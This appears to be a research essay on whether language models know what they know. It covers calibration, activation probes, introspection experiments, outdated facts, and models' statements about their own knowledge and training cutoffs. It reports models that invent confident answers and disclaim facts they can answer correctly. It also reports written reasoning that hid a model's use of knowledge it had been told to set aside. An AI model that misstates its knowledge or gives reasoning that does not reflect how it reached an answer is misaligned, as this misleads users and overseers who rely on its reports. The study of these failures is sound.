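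Asking many chatbots doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the Colombian questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which one. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that models asked separately for trading signals still agreed with one another. It also cites research in which agreement between models was a weak sign of correctness on medical questions.

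Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, and it may be more likely when the models were trained on different text. According to Boing Boing's *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks*, Charles C.Y. Wang of Harvard Business School had ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek assess about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT predicted share prices 12.5% higher than DeepSeek did, and its forecast errors were 13% larger. The proposed explanation is that ChatGPT's training data contained little of the negative coverage in the Chinese press. An investor who compared the two forecasts would at least have had a reason to investigate further.

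### Separating popularity from good judgement

Models would also give the same advice if they were all correct. An index fund is good advice for many people with $10,000 to invest, and 65 honest financial advisers might well recommend one too. To find out whether a model is exercising judgement or repeating a common view, researchers need cases where the common view is wrong.

They could write pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, and have experienced advisers agree on the right answer to each before any model is tested. One bakery might have loyal customers who will pay more for unusual bread, while its twin sells plain rolls to a hospital that always takes the lowest bid. A simple score is then:

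responsiveness = P(differentiate | first bakery) − P(differentiate | second bakery)

A perfect adviser scores 1 for responsiveness, and one who gives everybody the same advice scores 0. Suppose a model recommends differentiation to 95% of bakeries of the first kind and 90% of the second. Its responsiveness is only 0.05 (0.95 − 0.90). If nine out of ten real bakeries were of the first kind, its advice would still be right 86.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10), so an ordinary accuracy score would hide the fact that 90% of the less common bakeries get the wrong advice.

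Tests should present the same cases with the options in both orders, with plain descriptions in place of words like "commodification", and as open questions. If the preference disappears when the wording is plain, the model was responding to fashionable words. If it appears only when the model has to choose between options, it is largely an effect of the format.

None of this would show that frequency in the training text caused the preference. Wang and Suresh say they cannot separate the effect of the training text's make-up from the effects of human feedback, differences in translation or hidden adjustments by the provider. Twist and colleagues point out that Python only recently became the leading language on GitHub, the main public store of code, so an even sample of that code would contain a smaller share of Python than the models' answers did. They suspect that model developers favour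 Python when selecting training data or during post-training. Post-training may also have amplified an existing preference, an effect Liu and colleagues measured for survey opinions.

Preferences can also change between models when the amount of text about a tool probably hasn't changed much. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding assistant 2,430 open-ended requests. Its most common choice was to write custom code instead of using an existing product, which it did in 12 of the 20 tool categories. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a later test from the same firm, Amplifying, found that Claude models with an August 2025 cutoff wrote their own code in 11% to 14% of responses, while two with a January 2026 cutoff did so in about 21%. The alternatives included Redis (2009) and LaunchDarkly (2014), which all of these models would have encountered often.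 Five more months of web pages seem unlikely to explain the increase, and a change in post-training is a more plausible cause.

Researchers could test directly whether models recommend a strategy because it is common in their training text. They would train three copies of an open model on the same text, except that pages recommending low-cost strategies would make up 10% of the business advice for one copy, 50% for another and 90% for the third. They would then give all three identical post-training and test them on the paired bakeries before and after it. If frequency is the cause, copies trained on more low-cost advice should recommend low-cost strategies more often. If all three recommend differentiation only after post-training, post-training is the cause. If a copy trained mostly on low-cost advice still tells the first bakery to differentiate and the second to cut its prices, it is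 doing more than repeating the majority view.

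## Internal signals of what a model knows

Researchers have found differences in a model's computation between questions it can and cannot answer. Software could use these differences to detect when the model is likely to be wrong, then run a web search or add a warning. These differences indicate errors fairly well for facts the model never learned, but much less well for facts that have changed since its training.

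### Calibration

The simplest internal signal is the probability a model gives to its own answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with a probability of 80% are correct. Suppose a model answers 300 multiple-choice questions, and a researcher sorts the answers into three groups:

| Average probability | Answers | Correct | Gap |
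|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 2 points |
| 80% | 100 | 72 | 8 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 15 points |

The average gap, 8.3 points, is the expected calibration error. This model is overconfident, and most so when its probability is highest.

A calibrated model can still be useless for finding wrong answers. If it gives every answer a probability of 70% and gets 70% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but the probabilities don't show which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a confidence signal is higher for a randomly chosen question the model gets right than for a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

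Calibration also gets worse as the world changes. For example, a model might give a probability of 90% to each of 100 answers about treatment guidelines, and be right on 90 of them when training ends. If medical societies then replace the recommendations behind nine of those 90 answers, only 81 are still right, but the model's probabilities stay at 90%.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. Models post-trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated at first, but changing the temperature fixed much of this on several tests.

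The Anthropic team also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. For each trivia question, the model wrote 30 answers, and the share of correct ones became the target, so 21 correct answers gave a target of 0.7. The researchers then added an output to the model that gives one number per question, and retrained the whole model to bring that number close to the target.

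On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions of whether it would answer correctly had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, they scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on completing stories. Its predicted probabilities on these unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low. However, the predictions changed sensibly when the prompt included relevant text. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the predicted chance of a correct answer rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

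### Reading a signal with a probe

Most later studies leave the model as it is and use a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the model's activations. These are the numbers, usually thousands per token, that each layer of the model computes on the way to an answer. To build a probe, a researcher records the activations for a large set of questions, labels each question by whether the model answered it correctly, and finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

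score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The h's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a toy model has three activations, and a probe has weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.5. If a question produces the activations 2, −1 and 0.5, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the score is 0.65. Another question produces 0.5, 1 and 1.5, for a total of −0.4 and a score of 0.40. The probe therefore rates the model as more likely to answer the first question correctly. The researcher then checks the scores on questions the probe was not trained on.

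A high AUROC means the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use it when it writes its answer. Researchers test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked a model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a few recurring patterns from a large catalogue, to look for patterns that appeared almost entirely with known names or almost entirely with unknown ones.

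Researchers found one pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models that was active on known names and another that was active on unknown names. Each worked across all four subjects tested. The known-name pattern was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name pattern on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These patterns affect what the model writes. When the researchers strengthened the unknown pattern in the smaller Gemma model, it declined nearly every question. When they removed the pattern from the weights, it declined far fewer questions about unknown names. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the known pattern. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

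The pattern for unknown names seems to work partly through attention. Later parts of the model normally attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and strengthening the pattern reduces this attention. Ferrando and colleagues found the patterns in base models, so pre-training appears to produce the ability to recognise names. Post-training then connects this ability to declining to answer.

The team also checked 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs:

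| Model | Unknown pattern active | Known pattern active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The models could not have learned about these songs, so ideally the unknown pattern would be active every time. It was inactive for about a quarter to almost half of the songs. One likely reason is that song titles reuse common phrases and older titles, so a new song can look familiar.

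A model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact it is asked for. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another internal pattern that was stronger before wrong answers than before right ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary web text, the pattern was active on sentences about things nobody had disclosed or established, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

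### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. They found "can't answer" patterns that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognises the subject, "known answer" patterns suppress them, and the model answers.

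The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologised and declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" patterns for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, such as chess.

The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" patterns, although the model apparently could not recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those patterns strongly enough, the model declined to name one. It also declined, without intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous researchers.

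Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such cases as misfires. Once the "don't know" signal is off, the model makes up a plausible answer. A user would have more reason to worry about this when asking about a famous researcher than an obscure one, the opposite of what most people would expect.

The account is probably incomplete. The researchers had to make large changes to the activations to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" patterns was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples where it worked.

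### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A teacher can often predict which exam questions a pupil will get wrong just by reading them. A probe trained on a model's activations may do the same, and score well because it recognises hard questions. A model would have privileged access if its activations contained information about its own chance of success that an outside observer could not get from the question. The difference matters when a gap in knowledge is peculiar to one model, because an outside observer would miss it. For example, the developer's filters might have removed the pages about a rare disease.

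Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions of its own success reflect what that particular model knows. They compared two models of the same size and design, A and B, trained on different mixtures of text. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average predicted chance of success was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. The predictions therefore contained some information about each model's own knowledge, but only a little.

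*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports that several teams argued in 2025 that a model's internal states reveal little or nothing about what it knows that can't be learned from outside the model. Xiao and colleagues found that predictors based on the past answers of many models did about as well as probes of the model itself. Seo and colleagues traced much of the probes' success to superficial patterns in the questions.

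Ashuach and colleagues thought these comparisons might have hidden a real effect. For each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained two kinds of probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly. One used the model's own activations, and the other used those of a different model given the same question. The model's own activations gave no consistent advantage on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

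However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that detected whether Llama would succeed could therefore predict Qwen's success quite well without any information about Qwen. To remove this shortcut, the team scored the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

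On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions than the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, as expected if it came from recalling facts. On mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage, and on one dataset the outside probes were often better, so whether a model can solve a mathematics problem seems to depend mostly on the problem.

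The advantage on factual questions is real but very small. In a version of the test that added a fourth, larger model, the published differences imply that Gemma's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.53 on one set of trivia questions, compared with 0.50 for the best outside probe. Even at the most favourable layer, it reached only about 0.56. These cases are deliberately hard, but software that relied on such a signal would do little better than chance.

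The test also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. If a probe relies on signs that Llama will succeed, those signs mislead it on questions where Llama and Qwen differ. This doesn't undermine the conclusion much, because it can only happen if Llama's activations contain information about Llama in particular. A probe mostly picks up how hard a question is for any model, along with a little of what this model has learned.

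### Can a model report its own activations?

A model may be unable to use the information that a researcher's probe finds inside it. To introspect, the model itself would have to detect something about its internal state and report it. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by altering the activations of several Claude models and asking whether they detected the change.

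The experiment measures how a model's activations for a word such as "dust" differ from its average activations for other words. The researcher then adds this difference to the activations while the model answers a prompt explaining that someone may have injected a thought. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identifies the word correctly.

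Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Lindsey also tested whether injections simply made the model say yes more often, and found that they did not on unrelated questions whose answer was no. The base models Lindsey tried succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms, which suggests that the ability depends on post-training.

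Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is odd, without detecting a change to its activations. They added a third kind of trial, in which the activations are unchanged but the prompt says "You are obsessed with" followed by the word in question. A model that can detect injections should be able to tell these trials from those with an injection.

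Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, reproduced Lindsey's main result in the original two-way test. But both reported injected thoughts even when only the prompt had changed. In a three-way test, where the options were a changed prompt, changed activations and no change, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen strongly preferred "no change".

Claude might do better than these models, but Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the version Lindsey used. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence correctly and also name an unrelated word injected into their activations while they read it. This is some evidence that they can separate text from injected activations, although the task is easier than deciding whether the text or the injection caused an odd state.

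Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment closer to advice, in which prompts contradict something the model has learned, for instance by presenting Rome as the capital of France. The original experimenters measured how strongly the model's activations favoured its memory or the prompt, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. The model was right 42% to 54% of the time, which the experimenters took as evidence of introspection. But Singh and colleagues' probes did as well or better, at 48% to 57%, using only the model's encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any further processing. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up simple properties such as how common a name is.

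A model may need little self-examination to report correctly on its own activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked Ai2's OLMo 3 32B which one it was. Early in pre-training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. By the end, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even on an untrained model with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The alteration evidently leaves a trace obvious enough that a model could learn to report it without any broader access to its own computation.

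Nobody injects a thought when a patient asks about a drug. A model that could reliably detect injected words might still have no way to detect that it had never learned a guideline, and Lindsey warns that it is unclear how the results apply to more natural conditions. (Whether models' everyday statements about their knowledge are accurate is a separate question.)

### When outdated facts look familiar

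In the opening example, a medical society replaces its first-choice drug in August, two months after the chatbot's training text ends. If the society had kept the old drug, the chatbot would have the same weights and the same activations when a patient asked the same question, so no probe could detect the change. The condition and the drug are also very familiar, so the patterns that suppress a refusal should be active in either case.

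The first half of this argument is a matter of logic, but the second half predicts that ordinary signs of confidence will not identify outdated facts. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts that change from time to time, such as who coaches a team, leads a government, chairs an organisation or owns a company. For each of six open models, they labelled a fact as changed if the right answer at the model's cutoff differed from the right answer in April 2026.

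Existing methods picked out the changed facts with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. These methods included probes for correctness, measures of the model's uncertainty, and checks on whether it gives the same answer repeatedly. The prediction therefore holds for facts of this kind. A model may show no more uncertainty when it names last year's football coach than when it names the current one.

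But a probe trained to identify changed facts scored 0.80 to 0.93 on facts it had not seen in training. It made little use of the signals for correctness and uncertainty, and removing those signals from the activations hardly affected it. The researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, because a probe could otherwise do well just by detecting the year. They extended the test to 18 kinds of fact, training on 17 and testing on the remaining one, and the average score was 0.82.

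Activations can't contain information about events that happened after training, so the probe is presumably forecasting them. Football clubs replace their coaches more often than companies change owners, and a coach who has already been in the job for six years is a good candidate for replacement. The model learned a lot about such patterns during training.

One of the study's comparisons supports this explanation. In a simulation where only 20% of the answers could be checked, the probe found 63% of the outdated facts, while a simpler method based on how readily facts change found 49%. Some of the probe's success therefore probably comes from differences in how readily facts change, though it must also be using information that the simpler method lacks. A measure of the model's uncertainty about its first token found 45%. That is surprisingly high, since checking a random 20% of the answers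 would find only about 20% of the outdated facts, and it fits poorly with the near-chance results for uncertainty in the main test.

A forecast could still be useful, because software could use it to look up the name of a head coach every time and skip the boiling point of water, even if the model were equally confident of both. But to train such a probe, a developer would need examples of facts that had changed since the model's cutoff, and few would exist at release. Training on an older model's examples might help, if the pattern carries over to the newer model.

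A related probe distinguished outdated names from apparently invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, which fits the idea that an outdated answer is something the model learned rather than made up. A model can also give an outdated answer about something that changed before its cutoff, when its training text contains both the old and new versions. Its activations could in principle reveal this conflict, but the detector that Hossain and colleagues trained to find it did little better than guessing. Chi and colleagues, cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves the wrong knowledge as when it answers correctly.

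All this evidence is about names and other short facts. Elbadry and colleagues did not test medical guidelines, and each of their questions included a year, which patients' questions usually don't. A probe might learn that guidelines on obesity drugs change faster than those on broken wrists, but it would still need to apply that to a recommendation spread over several sentences.

The argument about overrepresented views is less well tested. Ashuach and colleagues found that a probe kept much of its success on factual questions when they reduced each question to its names and nouns, which suggests that the probe relies heavily on how familiar the concepts are. Concepts in advice about raising money and expanding fast are very familiar, so a probe would probably classify that advice as known even when a baker asks. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work, which does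 not distinguish the truth from what people say.

If the model's probabilities still reflect the 70/30 split among the training pages in the earlier example, software could use them to show the baker that opinions differ. This won't work if post-training has exaggerated the majority view, or if the bakers who are happy to stay small never wrote anything. Even when it works, it shows disagreement among writers, which may have little to do with this bakery.

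A researcher could test this directly with the paired bakeries described earlier. The researcher would train a probe on ordinary business questions with agreed answers, then apply it as the model advises the bakery with loyal customers and its twin, which sells plain rolls to a hospital. If the model tells both to differentiate and the probe's score is just as high for the second, the probe is rating the common view as known even where it is wrong. None of these studies ran this test.

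## What models say about their knowledge compared with what they know

A patient can't inspect a model's activations but can ask the chatbot whether it knows the current guideline. Researchers test how reliable such answers are by asking a model for a fact and, separately, whether it knows that fact. In the most detailed test, the leading models' claims gave real information about what they knew. But the models also said they didn't know many facts they could give when asked, and a one-line instruction changed their claims without changing their answers.

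### A test on dated financial facts

Financial analysts backtest a trading method by having a model predict past prices, but the results are misleading if the model learned those prices in training. Some analysts therefore ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as if it were an earlier date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a benchmark for checking whether these precautions work.

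FinDendro contains 2,226 American facts from 1999 to 2026. They consist of 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The correct answer is always the figure as first published.

One of the facts is the US inflation rate for June 2023, which was 3.0%. The options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and each model gets four separate prompts:

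1. **Value:** the model picks one of the four figures.
2. **Recall:** the model recalls the figure from memory. Each figure now appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess, which makes eight options.
3. **Predict:** the model predicts the figure. The eight options pair each figure with a claim to know the outcome already or an admission that it is a prediction.
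4. **Dated prediction:** the prompt repeats the third question but tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and answer as it would on that date.

A model can get many such facts right by assuming that nothing changes. For 47% of the numerical facts, the option closest to the previous month's figure is correct, so Qian and colleagues left those out when they measured knowledge. They kept the June 2023 fact because inflation in May was 4.0% and the closest option, 3.4%, is wrong.

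The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so the team averaged accuracy over rises, cuts and unchanged months. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores only a third. These controls leave 1,007 numerical facts with four options and 333 rate decisions with three, so guessing scores about 27%:

(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

### Correct answers that models disclaimed

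The table gives the results in percent. The claims come from the recall question, and all the accuracy figures come from the value question.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 48 | 58 | 29 |
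| Qwen 3.5 9B | 37 | 69 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | 71 | 38 | 31 |

GPT-5 knew much more than it claimed, but the first two columns exaggerate the gap because they cover different facts. Accuracy was measured on the 1,340 controlled facts, and claims on all 2,226. GPT-5 claimed to know 54% of the 1,109 controlled facts from before its knowledge ended and almost none of the 231 later ones, or about 45% of the controlled facts overall. The gap on the controlled facts is therefore about 31 points rather than 38.

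The claims are still useful, since GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a fact. It was less accurate on facts it said it didn't know, but part of that gap exists because it both knows more and claims to know more about some periods than others. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, the gap was 18 percentage points for GPT-5, 39 for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama and 8 for DeepSeek. The two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored not far above chance, so their claims are nearly useless.

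The disclaimers are harder to interpret. GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the right one, $55.51. Across all the share prices, it picked correctly 59% of the time and claimed to know 5% of them. The model may have known the exact prices and denied it, but partial knowledge would produce the same result. The answer options differ by about a typical monthly price change, so someone who remembered only that Intel traded in the mid-fifties could choose $55.51 and honestly deny knowing the price.

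The format also forces the model to claim either that it knows an answer or that it doesn't. If a model says "I know" only when it is nearly certain, it will say it doesn't know answers it is 60% sure of, and many of those will be right. A patient might well prefer that standard, but it doesn't suit an analyst running a backtest, because even partial knowledge of the outcome spoils the test. For the period before GPT-5's knowledge ended, 75% of the answers it said it didn't know were right, so discarding the facts it claimed to know would not have made the backtest valid.

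### Where the claims stop

Qian and colleagues also compared when each model's knowledge ends with when its claims of knowledge end. They defined the end of knowledge as the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, is above the midpoint between chance and the model's 2015–2020 accuracy. They defined the end of claims as the last quarter in which the model claims knowledge at more than half its 2015–2020 rate.

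| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Developer's stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 did very well here. It claimed to know facts up to the same quarter in which its knowledge ended, and it disclaimed knowledge of essentially every controlled fact after that. It got 33% of those later facts right, which is close to guessing. For someone seeking advice, recognizing this cutoff matters more than understating its knowledge of older share prices.

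But every question included a month and year, so GPT-5 could have done this by comparing that date with its own cutoff. A patient who asks which drug doctors try first gives no date, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 would detect that its recommendation is out of date.

Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. When Qian and colleagues tried other thresholds, this gap stayed at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, so the GPT-4o result is much less certain.

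Llama's claims may reflect familiarity with the period. In the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's scores stayed high until February 2023 and dropped again that September. So it had learned a lot about 2022, but not the month's inflation rate to one decimal place. A familiar subject can also suppress a model's tendency to decline to answer, as Anthropic's researchers found with well-known names, and a familiar year might do the same.

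These results cover one country and three kinds of monthly fact, with each prompt asked once. GPT-5 is also well behind today's best models. People don't give a chatbot eight options to choose from, as this test did, so its claims in ordinary conversation may be better or worse than these.

### Telling a model to answer from the past

When the prompt told GPT-5 to assume an earlier date, its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek's claims instead rose from 37% to 46%. When told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 again said it did not know Intel's January price and again chose $55.51.

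Dropping the claim arguably followed the instruction, since nobody knew the January price in December. But the answer should have changed too, and it didn't. A chatbot can therefore start to sound more modest without any change in its knowledge.

A similar instruction did affect performance in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026). They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The score for each forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have scored no better on events in their training data than on later ones, but it closed only 48% of that gap.

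Difficulty alone may not explain the scores on later questions. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, which the researchers treat as before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. The two models scored about the same on questions that were in neither's training data.

The instruction may have worked better here than in FinDendro because the formats differ. A model can partly discount what it knows by moving a probability towards 50%, but it has no such middle option when choosing an inflation rate. Even so, the models' written reasoning didn't reliably show whether they were still using later information. When Li and colleagues had models reason step by step under the instruction, over 98% of the reasoning contained no forbidden later information, yet the forecasts still benefited from it.

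A related problem in newer models is that naming a past date may lead them to use knowledge of what happened next, which an analyst wants them to leave out. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models' market predictions from monthly economic data, given with or without the date. In all six models from the 2026 generation, adding the date made predictions for crisis months more pessimistic relative to those for calm months. When the date was false, the pessimism tended to follow the false date.

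### Asking a model for its cutoff

A user can also ask a chatbot when its knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models, 23 of which had a cutoff published by their developers. Of those 23, six gave the developer's date and 17 gave an earlier one, though two were only a month off. Some errors were large. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered September 2022, while Anthropic's date was April 2024.

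A model can hardly learn its own cutoff from pre-training, because almost nobody has written about it yet, but the training text contains many statements about older chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models both gave September 2021 as their cutoff, which is nearly three years too early. That is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. They may have been repeating what people wrote about ChatGPT, in which case their answer is itself an overrepresented and outdated view. Post-training can also supply a date, as van Adrichem and colleagues found for the current year.

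A correct answer may show little self-knowledge. Three of the six models that gave the right date are Llama 3 models. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), Llama's chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message, includes the line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023". A model that answers "December 2023" may be copying the date from its prompt.

The same paper shows that just stating a date in the prompt can make a model decline questions it could otherwise answer. When the prompt gave the date as 25 February 1941, a small Llama model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 18.8 points, mostly because it declined to answer. When the researchers instead scored the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, accuracy fell by only 5.2 points, so most of the knowledge was still there. The other model families tested did not lose accuracy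 through refusals.

The cutoff dates developers give aren't exact either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. One reason is that developers may collect preference data for post-training after the main training text.

When a chatbot misstates its training cutoff, a date that is too early is safer than one that is too late, because it prompts people to check more often. But it can still mislead patients. If a chatbot says its knowledge ends in 2021, a patient may assume that it hasn't learned a 2023 guideline when it has, or dismiss a correct answer as outdated.

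### Whether text alone can reveal an invented answer

GPT-5 was right more often when it claimed to know the answer. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found the reverse in four open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Half of their 200 questions had known answers. The other half had no known answer, such as questions about invented diseases or future events. The models reported the highest confidence in plausible answers they had made up. Their stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is chance.

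Mason and Anand argue that the problem is not limited to these models. They claim that nobody who sees only the text can reliably tell an answer based on real information from a plausible invention, and they offer two proofs.

In the first, a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and an honest model should report its conclusion. In another it doesn't, and the model should decline. But the model receives the same question in both worlds, so it gives the same probabilities to the same answers. If honesty means doing the right thing with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the two requirements add up to:

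(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) = 2 − 2ε

The total is 1.8 when ε is 0.1, and it exceeds 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so no model can be honest in both worlds.

The arithmetic is correct, but the proof assumes the model would be the same if the facts were different. If Yamamoto had published the study, the training text would probably mention it, and training would have produced a different model. The proof fits the patient's case better, because the medical society changed its guideline after training ended. But examining the model's activations as well as its text wouldn't help there, since the activations would be the same whether or not the guideline had changed.

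The second proof concerns learning. Suppose a grader doesn't have the resources to check whether Yamamoto's study exists. The grader rewards the same answer equally whether or not the study exists, so training on that answer can't teach the model to tell the two cases apart. But the proof leaves out what the model learns from other questions. A grader who checks many easier cases might teach it to decline when a name is unfamiliar, and the habit could carry over to the question about Yamamoto. Mason and Anand limit their claim to checking answers while a model is in use, and they accept that graders can spend longer on each answer during training.

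Their experiment also shows that text contains some useful clues. An AUROC of 0.28 becomes 0.72 if a reader treats high confidence as a warning, though that requires knowing in advance that the model's confidence is reversed. The length of an answer had an AUROC of 0.63, because inventions tended to be wordier. Their preferred signal, entropy, reached 0.757. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

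H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

It is 0.33 if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 if it gives them 0.5 each.

Mason and Anand then compared ways of choosing which answers to check when someone can check only some of them. Without any checks, 75.8% of the models' responses were acceptable. The random column below is a calculation that assumes each check fixes any error it finds. The other columns are Mason and Anand's results.

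| Share of answers checked | Chosen at random | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Entropy was clearly the better guide to which answers to check, but choosing them by length also beat choosing at random. Entropy had a serious weakness with citations, because the models invented references more fluently than they recalled real ones. The questions didn't cover advice that was once right but has since been replaced, and earlier evidence suggests that a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether advice is outdated.

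The paper is more convincing about what users can see. Many providers no longer release token probabilities for their leading models, so a patient usually has only the text. But the text may include a guideline's name and year, which the patient can look up. Checking these is more useful than trying to judge how sure the chatbot sounds.

### Describing learned tendencies

The baker would need a different kind of self-report. A model that leans towards advice about fast growth would have to say so when asked, and it may not be able to.

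Models can sometimes describe their own tendencies without having been told about them. Betley and colleagues showed this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by training models on examples of a behaviour and then asking them about it. Lindsey recounts that a model trained to make risky choices called its own approach "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, trained on insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure".

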